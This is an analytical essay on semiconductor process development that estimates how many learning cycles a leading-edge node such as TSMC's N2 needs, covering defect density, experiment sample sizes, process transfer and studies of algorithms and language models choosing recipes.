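The starting yield has little effect on the estimate. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports that N2's 80 percent yield in 2024 applied only to certain batches. A repost on the SemiWiki forum puts the average yield at about 70 percent in March 2024, up from 35 percent in April 2023. Starting from 35 percent raises the initial D0 from 10 to nearly 16, but with eight cycles, the share of defects each cycle must remove rises only from 44 to 47 percent. The pace of improvement hardly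 changes either, because going from 35 to 70 percent yield also takes about a threefold fall in defects.

To give a cycle count, this formula needs a removal rate from another source. The 2003 ITRS targets imply a rate of 21 to 48 percent per cycle, so a hundredfold fall would take 7 to 20 cycles. These were only targets, but they suggest that the industry considered the rates in the table achievable.

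According to TSMC's abstract, N2's SRAM yield was around 90 percent or higher by late 2024, which implies a defect density (D0) of about 1.6. Defect density had therefore fallen more than sixfold in about 20 months. If each learning cycle took 120 days, that is a drop of 31 percent per cycle. At that rate, a hundredfold drop would take 12 cycles, or just over four years, but N2 was in volume production after 32 months at most.

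### Why SRAM defects overstate the distance

This mismatch most likely arises because the hundredfold figure is too high. It comes from comparing the defect density (D0) of an SRAM array with that of commercial products, but the array is more sensitive to defects.

At the rate above, N2's SRAM would have had a D0 of about 1.1 in April 2025. A SemiWiki user inferred from TSMC's chart that the ordinary D0 was below 0.2 at that time. If so, the SRAM figure overstated the D0 for products at least fivefold. Dividing the April 2023 value by five as a rough correction gives a starting D0 of about 2. Reaching 0.1 from there is a twentyfold reduction, which takes 8 cycles, or 32 months, if D0 falls 31 percent per cycle.

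The result matches N2's schedule almost exactly, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 0.2 is one person's reading of a chart without numbers and the 31 percent depends on the assumed 120 days. With 50-day cycles, the same improvement would take about 20 cycles at 14 percent per cycle. The correction does show that a fivefold difference between SRAM and product defects is enough to explain the gap.

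SRAM yield can also understate the remaining work, because a processor has many more kinds of pattern that can fail. TSMC tested N2 on a logic chip with processor and graphics blocks and more than three billion gates, but the abstract gives no yield for it.

Engineers were also working on transistor speed, and a cycle that raised performance but left D0 unchanged would look wasted by this measure.

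### Comparing the estimates

The estimates cover different parts of a node's development, so their numbers shouldn't be averaged.

| Evidence | What it covers | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang | One generation, around 130 nm | about 6 |
| Semiconductor Engineering | A FinFET process, until ready for production | 8–12 |
| ITRS, 2003 edition | 30 to 80 percent yield | 3–8 |
| N2's schedule, 120 to 240 days per cycle | April 2023 to volume production | 4–8 |
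| The same, with 20 months added | First silicon to volume production | 7–13 |
| N2's defects, 25 to 44 percent removed per cycle | SRAM D0 of 10 to product D0 of 0.1 | 8–16 |

Semiconductor Engineering's estimate of 8 to 12 cycles and the estimate of 7 to 13 from N2's extended schedule come closest to covering the whole period from first silicon to volume yield on a modern process. The first is based on an industry rule of thumb and the second on TSMC's dates and yields, so their agreement is the best support for a range of 8 to 12. Chiang's estimate of six is lower, as expected for a process with far fewer layers. The defect estimate is consistent with the range but can't narrow it.

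The range depends a good deal on the definitions. The next table starts from a base case of four years and 150 days per cycle and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Base case: 48 months from first silicon to volume production, 150 days per cycle | 10 |
| Start when SRAM yield passes 50 percent (32 months) | 6–7 |
| Stop at risk production, a year earlier | 7 |
| Stop nine months into volume production | 12 |
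| Diagnosis takes as long as the fab run (240 days per cycle) | 6 |
| Three-month cycles, as in Semiconductor Engineering's estimate | 16 |
| Hot lots in 50 days, plus a month for testing and diagnosis | 18 |

A company that only needs its first usable chips and can accept a process that may still change can reasonably stop at risk production. SemiAnalysis reports that risk production generally starts a year before high-volume manufacturing, and N2 had already reached that stage in late 2024.

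The number of cycles depends even more on the defect density (D0) at which a company is willing to start selling than on what the milestone is called. At N2's rate of improvement, going from a D0 of 0.5 to 0.1 takes about 17 months, or three to four cycles of 150 days. Intel began selling 18A chips at a much higher defect density than TSMC usually accepts, so a count that stops at volume production would make 18A look quicker to develop than it was. An AI developer that accepted the scrap from starting at a D0 of 0.5 would save the same 17 months.

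Assuming shorter cycles raises the count without making the node any harder to develop. With hot lots, the count rises from 10 to 18 because more cycles fit into the same four years, so each cycle must have taught the engineers less. A newcomer therefore can't estimate its schedule by multiplying the lowest count from one source by the shortest cycle from another. Six cycles of 50 days would bring up a node in ten months. That is faster than TSMC brought up its 130-nanometre node, which had less than a third as many mask layers.

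## What decides how much a cycle teaches?

How much engineers learn from a given number of wafers varies widely, even within one company. In *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, Bohn and Lapré (2011) describe a chipmaker that sometimes needed fewer than 10 units of production to raise yield by 10 percentage points, and sometimes more than 200. They disguised the size of a unit. Their explanations for the variation include better systems for running and observing experiments, knowledge carried over from other products, and more resources for experiments at some times than at others.

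### Volume, cycles and deliberate experiments

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields rose because engineers deliberately worked on them, rather than as a by-product of volume. In the traditional learning curve, costs fall as a factory's total output grows, as if its staff improved simply through practice. Under that model, the quickest route to a high yield would be to run as many wafers as possible.

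*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes the data and results of an earlier version of this analysis. The data came from Berkeley's Competitive Semiconductor Manufacturing study, a benchmarking programme in which Leachman also took part. It tracked the defect densities of new processes over time at fabs making memory, logic and custom chips. Hatch and Mowery used a statistical model to look for what made defects fall faster, and growth in volume explained only part of it. Fabs could also speed up learning by assigning more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving. They needed this work to fix steps that strayed outside their tolerances, a problem that is especially serious in new processes.

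The model can't fully separate the effect of engineering effort from that of good management. Each fab decided how many engineers to assign, and a company that did this well probably did other things well too. Companies still differed after the model accounted for the practices it measured. The data are also from the 1990s, when the smallest features were about 0.35 micrometres. But a modern process has more steps that can go wrong, so there is little reason to think deliberate work matters less now.

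When these fabs introduced a new process, their older processes improved more slowly because the new one took up scarce engineering time. A newcomer would have no older processes to neglect, but it would also have no experienced engineers to transfer from them. A bad start might also hold it back. Fabs whose new processes began with very high defect densities found it hard to catch up with the others, especially at the smallest feature sizes.

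Many fab engineers think the number of learning cycles matters most. FabTime's *Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2004) published nine replies from readers on whether faster fabs have better yields. Ellis Errett of Sandia National Laboratories, who had spent most of 35 years in wafer fabrication, wrote that a development line with results every three to five weeks would succeed much sooner than one with results every ten weeks. He had no figures for this, but said he had seen it many times.

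Another reply shows why good figures are hard to get. Madhav Kidambi's fab at Infineon changed its rule for choosing which lot to process next, and found that yields were better when cycle times were shorter. But engineers were also changing the process to improve yield, and the site's statistician thought it would be hard to prove a connection. Kidambi's colleague Bernhard Renelt pointed out that low yield can also lengthen cycle times, because a lot with a problem may sit on hold for days while engineers examine and rework it. FabTime, which sells cycle-time management software, concluded that shorter cycles do speed up yield learning, but the replies are evidence of what experienced engineers believe rather than a measurement of the effect.

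These views are compatible with Hatch and Mowery's results. Experiments raise yield, but each one uses wafers and takes at least part of a cycle to produce a result. A fab that runs more cycles without planning better experiments may therefore learn little from the extra cycles.

Experiments also compete with production for the same machines. Terwiesch and Bohn modelled this trade-off in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (2001). Early in a ramp, chips sell for high prices, so every experimental wafer costs a lot in lost sales. But early learning is also worth more, because more of the production is still to come. Under some conditions, the best policy is to use the whole fab for experiments at first, then switch entirely to production. Real fabs make the change more gradually. According to Bohn and Lapré, they normally start with only experiments, then give experiments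 a quota such as 5 percent of capacity, and run none near the end of the process's life.

A company that is short of chips may be tempted to start production too early. Appleyard and colleagues describe a memory maker, under the pseudonym Supreme Technologies, whose new process was running late. To recover some lost sales, its managers started making chips for sale in the development fab before engineers fully understood the process. This may have delayed the project further, since installing machines and training operators took engineers' time. An AI developer that built a fab because it couldn't buy enough chips would face the same temptation.

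### How many wafers it takes to see a fix

Even a well-planned experiment can fail to give an answer because yields vary by chance. Suppose one defect kills 2 percent of chips and engineers run a split to test a fix that would cut this to 1 percent. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and accept a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where there is none. The number of chips they need for each setting is:

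n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages being compared, written as fractions, and 7.85 follows from the chosen 5 and 80 percent.

If tests can identify which chips this defect killed, engineers compare a 2 percent loss with a 1 percent loss and need about 2,300 chips per setting. If they can see only the total yield, they might be comparing 60 percent with 61 percent, which takes about 37,500 chips per setting. The improvement is one percentage point in both cases, but total yield also varies with everything else that kills chips.

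At 500 chips per wafer, that is 5 wafers per setting if engineers can identify the defect and 75 if they can't. The first experiment fits in one lot of 25 wafers, while the second fills six lots.

Both numbers are calculated as if each chip were a separate coin toss, so that wafers differ only by chance. In practice, wafers also differ for reasons unrelated to the experiment. The last column of the table adds a modest amount of this variation, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points for the share of chips killed by the defect and 3 percentage points for total yield.

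| What engineers can measure | Chips per setting | Wafers per setting | Wafers per setting if wafers also vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips killed by this defect (2% or 1%) | 2,300 | 5 | 9 |
| Total yield (60% or 61%) | 37,500 | 75 | 217 |

With the same variation, splitting a single lot in half can reliably detect only changes in total yield of about 4 percentage points or more. That is enough to find the large faults of a young process, but not most of the smaller ones that remain later. The variation between Intel's 18A wafers would have raised this threshold. Reducing the variation between wafers raises yield and also makes every later experiment more informative.

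Engineers need far more wafers to detect improvements in small faults. If a process change cuts the share of chips lost to a defect from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, they need about 47 wafers per setting to detect the improvement when tests can identify the defect. When they can see only a total yield of about 90 percent, they need about 2,800 per setting, even without extra variation between wafers.

Experiments that are too small also increase the share of adopted changes that do nothing. Suppose engineers test 100 changes, of which 10 help and 90 make no difference. With an 80 percent chance of detecting each real improvement, they find eight, and about two of the useless changes look helpful by luck. If their samples are so small that the chance of detection is only 20 percent, they find two real improvements and still have about two false ones, so about half of the changes they adopt do nothing.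 Real results may be worse, since Bohn and Lapré write that in mature processes most ideas for changes do harm.

A short loop can reduce noise as well as save time. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a fault that slows chips down and seems to come from the tenth of 30 layers. Engineers split a lot of 24 wafers, giving 14 a new treatment at that layer and 10 the old one. If they wait until the chips are finished, the result takes another 42 days and includes variation from all 30 layers. If they can measure the relevant electrical property on a test structure straight after the tenth layer, they get a much clearer answer within days, but they must understand the fault well enough to know what to measure. They must still check the speed of the first finished chips, in case later steps interact with the change.

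Identifying faults is therefore very valuable, and AI methods might help with it. In the first example, identifying faults reduced the number of wafers fifteenfold without making any wafer move through the process faster.

### Why some learning has to happen in order

Leachman's observation that large losses hide smaller ones follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose a large fault ruins 60 percent of chips and a small one independently ruins 5 percent. Fixing the small fault first would raise the yield from 38 to 40 percent, and engineers would need about 19 wafers per setting to detect the change in total yield. If they first reduced the share of chips ruined by the large fault to 10 percent, fixing the small one would raise the yield from 85.5 to 90 percent, which they could detect with 2 wafers per setting.

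Better tests can remove some of this dependence. If engineers can see two faults separately, they can work on both in the same cycle. But some faults make others impossible to measure. For instance, engineers can't measure how fast a chip's transistors are if its power line is broken.

Fixing a fault can also create a new one. If engineers thicken a film to stop current leaking through it, the next etch might no longer reach the bottom of the deepest holes. They may not discover this until the first wafers with the thicker film reach the final test, and they then have to adjust an etch that was working well. Appleyard and colleagues found that even steps carried over unchanged from an older process often behaved unexpectedly once engineers combined them with new ones.

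Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, built a mathematical model that tracks how good the recipe could be and how well the fab knows how to carry it out. Learning effort increases the fab's knowledge, while each change to the recipe makes part of that knowledge obsolete. How much becomes obsolete depends on how complex the process is and how strongly its steps affect one another. They compare the effect of a change to a pianist moving from a practised easy piece to a harder one, who plays badly at first despite having forgotten nothing.

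In this model, a fab can sometimes do best by postponing improvements to its recipe, even when they are free to make. This is most likely when the fab initially understands the process poorly, learning is difficult, and the product has a short life with fast-growing demand. A leading-edge node meets most of these conditions. Intel had early trouble with 18A when it tried to improve performance and yield together, as the model would predict for a company that keeps changing its recipe while still learning to carry it out.

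The number of new steps matters for the same reason. About 90 percent of the steps in Supreme Technologies' process were new, compared with 50 to 55 percent in a typical one. The project ran about a year late, and managers later admitted that such an ambitious process had been a mistake. Multiplex Electronics, another company in the same research, tried to keep at least 70 percent of its steps and equipment from one generation to the next. Two companies are too few to prove the point, especially since one made memory and the other logic, but TSMC's habit of adding one large change at a time follows similar reasoning.

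### Moving a process to another fab

When a company moves a process from its development fab to a production fab, many things change at once. Hatch and Mowery found that the company loses some of its knowledge in the move because part of what its engineers learned was specific to the first fab. Companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had a dedicated development fab, placed it near the production fab and used the same equipment in both.

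Intel's solution, which it began using around 1991, is a policy called "copy exactly." The production fab uses the same machines and recipe as the development fab, and engineers can propose changes only after yields are high. Mowery told a workshop that the copying extended to the lengths of pipes, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). He saw this as an admission that nobody understood the process well enough to know which differences mattered, and said process development still relied heavily on trial and error.

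Intel's results suggest that copying worked. Terwiesch and Xu compare its 1.0-micrometre process, the last it moved without the policy, with its later 0.5-micrometre process. Yields fell after the first move, but after the second they continued along the development fab's curve. The two processes also differed in other ways, and the Intel Foundation helped pay for the research. Chiang agreed that copying lowered the risk but thought it raised costs. He told the Computer History Museum that new machines become more efficient within a year, and that TSMC would adopt them while Intel would not.

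Multiplex Electronics avoided the first move by developing each process in a fab large enough to begin commercial production. It later transferred the process to an even larger fab. Its development fab produced up to seven times as many wafers per week as Supreme Technologies' did. Production engineers spent six months to a year there before returning to run the process in their own fab.

A newcomer that licenses a process can buy the recipe, and perhaps the same machines, but some of what the original engineers know applies only to their fab. Training helps, but Rapidus's IBM-trained engineers still had to make the process work on different machines. Licensing can therefore save a newcomer some learning cycles, but it doesn't let the newcomer start where the licensor stopped.

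### What small samples miss

Some faults appear only in volume production. In the late 1990s, such a fault in the insulating film on TSMC's 180-nanometre node forced the company to replace it. Chips need an insulator between their metal wires, and engineers had begun replacing silicon dioxide with materials that let signals travel faster. On the previous node, TSMC had used a fluorine-doped glass deposited from a vapour. For the new one, it chose HSQ, a material it could spread as a liquid over a spinning wafer and then bake. This was cheaper and left a flatter surface.

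HSQ passed every reliability test in development, but chips made with it developed reliability problems after production began. TSMC's engineers worked through Christmas and Chinese New Year to switch back to the older glass, and the node was late. Texas Instruments had the same experience with HSQ, which suggests TSMC's tests were not unusually careless. Chiang thought HSQ shrank differently from the vapour-deposited glass and put the chip under stress, but said he could not explain it further.

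A small sample may miss a rare failure. If one chip in 10,000 fails, a test of 1,000 chips has a 90 percent chance of finding no failures at all. Finding no failures in 1,000 chips rules out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A production run of a million chips would contain about 100 failures, enough for customers to notice.

Chiang gave no failure rate, so different conditions in the production fab may have caused the failure instead. A production fab spreads the work over more machines, each slightly different, and some of its wafers may have stressed the film in ways that development wafers did not. Testing more development wafers would catch a rare failure, but it might not catch one that depended on conditions in the production fab.

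TSMC did learn something useful from the failure. At 130 nanometres, IBM and its partners chose another spin-on insulator, while Chiang refused to use one again and picked a vapour-deposited material. IBM's choice had reliability problems, and by Chiang's account TSMC became the first company to ship chips that combined copper wiring with this type of insulator. He called this luck. One bad experience with a different material was not strong evidence against all spin-on insulators, but it led TSMC to the right decision.

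Higher production volume can help engineers learn by giving them more wafers to compare, even though volume teaches them nothing by itself. Detecting the fix for a 0.2 percent defect from total yield took about 5,600 wafers across both settings. Few development lines could spare that many, but a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month would start them in less than two days. TSMC's claim that production volume and product variety speed up defect reduction, which Tom's Hardware reported in April 2025, may therefore be consistent with Hatch and Mowery's findings, although it sounds like the view they rejected.

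However, if yield falls on wafers that went through one machine, and those wafers also spent longer in a queue, ordinary production data alone may not show whether the machine or the delay caused the drop. The data also contain no information about settings the fab has never tried. Production volume is therefore most useful for revealing faults, and engineers still need controlled splits to confirm the cause and test a fix.

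Product variety also helps, because each design has its own patterns and a fault that one customer's chip never triggers may ruin another's. N2's many finished designs and quickly falling defects fit TSMC's claim. But the published N2 curve stops before volume production, so large production volumes can't explain the fall it shows. Variety might explain it, although a process with good early yields also attracts more customers, and TSMC's chart doesn't show which came first.

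An AI developer that made only one or two large processors would have much less variety to learn from. It could add variety by making chips for other companies too, or by filling some wafers with test patterns that imitate other kinds of design, though using wafers for test patterns would mean making fewer processors.

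## How much more could AI learn from each cycle?

AI can help engineers at every stage of a learning cycle, from choosing recipes to working out why chips failed. The best measurements of how much it helps come from the start of the cycle and cover single processing steps, such as one etch. In one simulated test, an expert working with an algorithm spent about half as much to find a recipe as the expert did alone. Engineers also need full-flow cycles to find faults caused by interactions between steps, so this result doesn't mean a new node would need half as many.

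### Simulating a step before running it

A process simulator calculates what a recipe, the list of settings for one machine, will do to a wafer. For an etch, it estimates how many ions and reactive particles reach each point on the surface and how fast they remove material there. It then moves the surface accordingly and repeats the calculation. The simulator in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) took less than ten minutes per recipe. The paper reports that testing a recipe on a real wafer costs more than $1,000.

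Simulation hasn't replaced experiments because its equations contain many unknown parameters and take a long time to solve, according to *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the abstract of a talk about the same research. Engineers therefore calibrate simulators against wafers they have already processed.

A rough simulation can make up for some missing data. *Analytics-statistics mixed training and its fitness to semisupervised manufacturing* (2019) used a simple physical model of a deep etch to generate extra training examples for a neural network. The network's prediction error fell significantly, although the simulated examples were only partly correct.

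Where a fab has enough past production data, a statistical model can replace the simulator for some tasks. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) uses the recipe for making a light sensor to predict how strongly the sensor will amplify its signal, and can also search for recipes that should reach a chosen target. It marks predictions as less trustworthy for recipes far from any the fab has run. Engineers can use such a model to discard unpromising recipes before testing them on wafers, but it is least reliable for the unfamiliar recipes that a new node requires.

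Software can also catch some systematic faults before anyone makes a mask. Light blurs and distorts small patterns, so engineers alter the shapes on the mask to compensate. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model process manuals and lets it edit the recipe for these corrections, test the result in commercial software and keep notes on what worked. On both chip layers tested, its largest error in the position of a printed edge was smaller than that of each of seven other methods. The printed patterns were simulated, so the improvement on real wafers could be smaller.

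### Choosing the next experiment

An etch machine can have more than 100 trillion possible combinations of settings, or recipes, and engineers typically test about a hundred. Bayesian optimisation is a common way to choose which to test. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of each untested recipe and how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks a recipe that is predicted to work well or whose result would be informative. Once that recipe has been tested, the algorithm adds the result to its data and repeats.

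In 2023, Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, compared this method with human engineers in a simulated game. Players had to find a recipe of 11 settings that would etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide and meet six requirements, including the hole's depth and width. A random recipe had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of success. Each recipe cost $1,000 to test, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000.

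Six process engineers with doctorates played. They got close to the target quickly but then struggled to meet all six requirements at once. The best spent $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress.

The researchers ran three algorithms 100 times each, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. They let one run continue past the engineer's budget, and it cost $739,000. In an interview in Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, Kanarik said the algorithms "just got lost" at the beginning because they had no map of where good recipes might be.

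The algorithms did much better after the best engineer had made the early choices and handed over the results so far, with a narrower range for each setting. The narrower ranges alone made a random recipe 90 times as likely to succeed. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little guidance, and by a later one the engineer had already spent money on slow fine-tuning. The engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95 percent of their recipes. An algorithm can change them all at once, which helps near the target, where a change that meets one requirement can easily violate another.

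Handing over from the engineer to an algorithm halved the cost but may have barely changed the number of consecutive rounds. The best engineer tested 84 recipes in 21 batches, for a total of $105,000. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch, so each recipe took a separate round and cost $2,000. The table shows how many rounds $52,000 buys if the engineer tests four recipes per batch before handing over.

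| Engineer's spending before handover | Engineer's rounds | Algorithm's rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| $20,000 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| $30,000 | 6 | 11 | 17 |

The extra rounds matter little when each one tests a single etch step, which needs only one machine and a microscope, but they would matter a great deal if each were a full-flow cycle. An algorithm for full-flow cycles would have to propose many experiments at once, choosing them before it had seen any of their results.

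In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) report a much larger improvement on a similar etching task. They train one neural network to imitate the machine and a second to work backwards from the desired result to a recipe. The second network then needs only five rounds of correction on the machine itself, which they compare with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer.

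The comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The 84 are individual recipes, which the engineer tested in 21 rounds, and the five exclude the data used to train the first network. The machine was also simulated. The winning recipe etched a hole 2,256 nanometres deep, and the minimum was 2,250, so a 0.3 percent drift in depth on a real machine could make it fail.

Tests on real wafers have given more modest results. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose 11 settings for a laser that cuts finished wafers into chips. The search started with quick microscope checks and moved on to breaking chips to test their strength only after it had found promising settings. On production wafers, it took about three weeks and four wafers, while an engineer typically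 needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers.

The best recipe the algorithm tested in its search cut 2.81 wafers an hour, slightly fewer than the 3.01 of an engineer's recipe. A recipe calculated from the algorithm's final model reached 3.25, and an engineer then refined it to 4.03, 34 percent faster than the human recipe. The algorithm went first and the engineer last, the reverse of Lam's order, so the best division of labour probably depends on the task. The search needed only a technician to run it, so it could free engineers for other work even when it saves no time.

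### Language models that plan experiments

A language model might supply some of the early guidance that Lam's algorithms lacked, because it has learned some process physics from its training text. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested this on a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition, which grows a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. In a good process, the surface stops reacting once it is full, so longer exposures add nothing. Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5, had to find exposures just long enough to fill the surface.

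The models usually averaged 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as human researchers report using. An earlier Bayesian search needed almost ten times as many, though it also had to choose how long to flush out each gas. Hints reduced the number of experiments needed. On one process, o3 averaged 21 experiments without any prior information and between 13 and 16 with one hint about the process.

The models were worse at noticing that a process was flawed. Yanguas-Gil added a side reaction that kept the film growing, so no exposure could be correct. The agent recognised the flaw in only 3 of 10 runs when the side reaction was mild, and in 5 or 6 of 10 when it was stronger. When it missed the flaw, it had generally not tried long enough exposures. Such a mistake could be expensive in a fab. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, warns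 that contamination or low yield can spread through several later steps before anyone detects it.

By September 2026, a newer model had planned experiments on a real machine. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The first two mirrors used the laboratory's recorded deposition rates, and their layer pairs were about 20 percent too thick.

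From measurements of those mirrors, the model worked out that carbon was building up faster than the records indicated. It also assumed that each layer took about six seconds to start growing:

Thickness = rate × (time − 6 seconds)

The error fell to 2.26 percent on the next mirror and 0.79 percent on the one after. Running the model for the whole project cost about $42.

Two corrections is fast, but the problem had few unknowns. People also took the measurements and amended the model's instructions seven times. The researchers had planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe for comparison but never did. The study therefore shows that a language model can learn from real experiments, but not that it learns more from each one than an engineer would. In one run, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the model had no way to check, so the run finished normally with nothing in the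 machine.

### Getting more answers from each lot

Engineers can learn more from the same number of wafers by changing several settings at once. Suppose they want to test three changes on 24 wafers. They could leave 6 wafers unchanged and use 6 for each change, so that every comparison is between two groups of 6. If they instead ran all eight combinations of the three changes on 3 wafers each, every change would be present on 12 wafers and absent from 12, so each comparison would use all 24.

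This halves the variance, a measure of random error, in each estimated effect. It can also reveal whether one change works only in combination with another. Ten changes give 1,024 combinations, so an algorithm can use earlier results to choose a useful subset. Statisticians have designed such experiments for decades, so AI deserves only part of the credit. But the engineers in Lam's game rarely changed more than two settings at once, which suggests room for improvement. Single-wafer machines would make mixed lots easier to run, and Ishimaru expects AI to help Rapidus learn more from the data these machines produce.

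Test structures can also provide information that a finished processor can't. A via chain, for example, is a long string of the tiny vertical connections that join wiring layers. One broken via breaks the whole chain. If one via in 100 million is broken, a processor with a billion vias will contain ten broken ones on average and almost never work. Even if engineers halved that failure rate, fewer than 1 percent of processors would work, so the improvement would be easy to miss.

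A chain of 10 million vias would fail about 10 percent of the time before the fix and 5 percent after it. Engineers could reliably detect that difference with about 480 chains per setting, which would fit on a handful of wafers. They would also know that vias were the problem. Because a via chain needs no transistors, engineers can build it in a short loop. AI could help choose the test structures and analyse the results, but much of the benefit comes from the structures themselves.

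Sensor readings can give engineers an answer even earlier. Machines record gas flows, power and pressure as they run, and some also record the light from the plasma. In virtual metrology, a model uses these readings to predict a measurement that nobody has taken. Fabs usually measure only a sample of wafers, so a good model could reveal faults on the rest. If the model showed on day 30 of a 120-day run that an etch was too shallow, engineers could start a corrected lot 90 days earlier than by waiting for the final test.

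*Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) predicts etch depth at 89 points on each wafer. Its data cover fewer than 100 wafers, etched in lots of ten without cleaning in between. Residue and other changes in the chamber made the results drift over each lot, so the data include thousands of depth measurements but fewer than ten examples of how the machine drifts over a lot. A model could look accurate on wafers from a familiar lot and do worse on the next one. Even a perfect prediction of etch depth would not show whether the finished chip works.

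### Finding out why chips failed

AI could probably do most to reduce the number of full-flow cycles by improving diagnosis. If ten faults are present, engineers need five cycles if they can identify and fix two per cycle, but only three if they can identify and fix four. Identifying the defect that made a chip fail also greatly reduces the number of wafers needed to test a fix. Better diagnosis can't help with faults that don't exist yet, such as those caused by the fixes.

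Processors contain circuits that let a tester load known values and read out the results. When a chip gives wrong results, software simulates possible defects and keeps those that would produce the same errors. This may leave, say, ten suspect locations out of millions. Engineers could then cut the chip open to check these locations, but checking every one on every chip would take far too long.

Combining results from many failed chips narrows the search. Suppose one type of contact makes up 1 percent of all connections. It would appear by chance in about 10 percent of lists of ten suspects. If it appears in 40 percent of them, it probably caused about a third of the failures. Engineers can then open a few of the failed chips to confirm the cause. Machine learning can make this comparison for many types of contact, wire and transistor at once, and can separate causes that often appear on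 the same lists.

Software can also group wafers by the pattern of their failed chips. An image classifier learns to recognise patterns, such as rings or scratches, from examples engineers have labelled. A clustering algorithm groups similar wafers without labels, so it is more useful for a new node with unfamiliar faults. However, an engineer still has to work out what each group means.

High accuracy can be misleading for such classifiers when most wafers don't have the pattern. Suppose 50 of 1,000 wafers have a ring of failures. A classifier finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Its accuracy is about 95 percent, but more than half of the wafers it flags have no ring. A classifier that never flagged anything would also be 95 percent accurate. Engineers need to know what share of the rings a classifier finds and what share of its flags are false.

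Once engineers have a group of bad wafers, they look for a machine or step the wafers have in common. According to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, a lot of wafers made at 16 nanometres or below can go through 1,000 to 2,000 closely linked steps. Storing all the images, sensor logs and measurements for that lot can take 300 to 800 gigabytes. Fabs have historically kept only samples or summaries, so the evidence needed to explain a failure was sometimes missing.

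But keeping everything produces false alarms. If software checks 1,000 to 2,000 steps and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, it will wrongly flag about 50 to 100 of them. A stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms but may also hide the real cause. A language model could help by reading maintenance records and ruling out machines that couldn't have produced the pattern. Engineers would still need a split or physical evidence to prove the cause.

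### What chipmakers and suppliers report

TSMC reports using machine learning in yield analysis, process control, virtual metrology, defect inspection and equipment failure detection. It is also introducing generative AI to speed up engineering analysis and the detection of process variation. TSMC describes the effects in general terms, such as "remarkable results in yield improvement", but doesn't say how many cycles or months AI has saved.

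At TSMC's 2026 symposium, senior vice president Cliff Hou gave a similar account. In *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*, Nenni (2026) reports that TSMC uses generative AI to fine-tune process settings, with the stated aim of getting more output from existing fabs while it builds new ones. Nenni also reports that TSMC has cut the time from development to volume production by 30 percent for one chip-packaging technology and 75 percent for another. However, these savings apply to packaging, and he does not credit them to AI.

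PDF Solutions, which sells test structures and analysis tools that help chipmakers find the causes of yield loss, makes more specific claims. In its marketing material, it promises to "increase learning rates by up to 2x" and cut ramp times by up to half. It also claims that its test structures accelerate learning by "up to 200% or more", which would normally mean at least three times the original rate. It gives no data for either figure, and "up to" would be accurate even if most customers gained much less.

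Doubling the learning rate would make each cycle achieve as much as two ordinary ones, so a hundredfold fall in defects that normally takes 12 cycles would take 6.

A contributor to a SemiWiki thread, Chen's *Morgan Stanley reports Intel 18A yield at 50%*, wrote that Lip-Bu Tan had brought PDF Solutions into Intel to help with yield. Even if this is true, 18A's progress is poor evidence for the "2x" claim, because Intel was also stabilising transistor performance and sharing more data with suppliers. The same thread quotes Intel's finance chief as saying that the company had let its days per mask layer rise slightly while it brought yields under control. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

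### Why a new node is difficult for AI

Chipmakers keep the best data secret. TSMC's employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and in 2025 the company made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. The wafer maps, sensor logs and diagnoses from that production could give a model examples of many more kinds of fault than public research could. An AI developer might have a better language model than TSMC does, but its new fab would start with almost no data of its own. It could buy some knowledge from equipment makers or license a process, but the licensor's data would come from different machines.

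Even TSMC has few examples of what matters most on a new node, which Kanarik and colleagues call the "little data" problem. A chess program can generate millions of practice games, but each process experiment uses an expensive wafer. The researchers expect that engineers will always need new data close to the target, because interactions between settings matter most there. A general model of etching may suggest a reasonable starting recipe but still leave the result a few nanometres off target.

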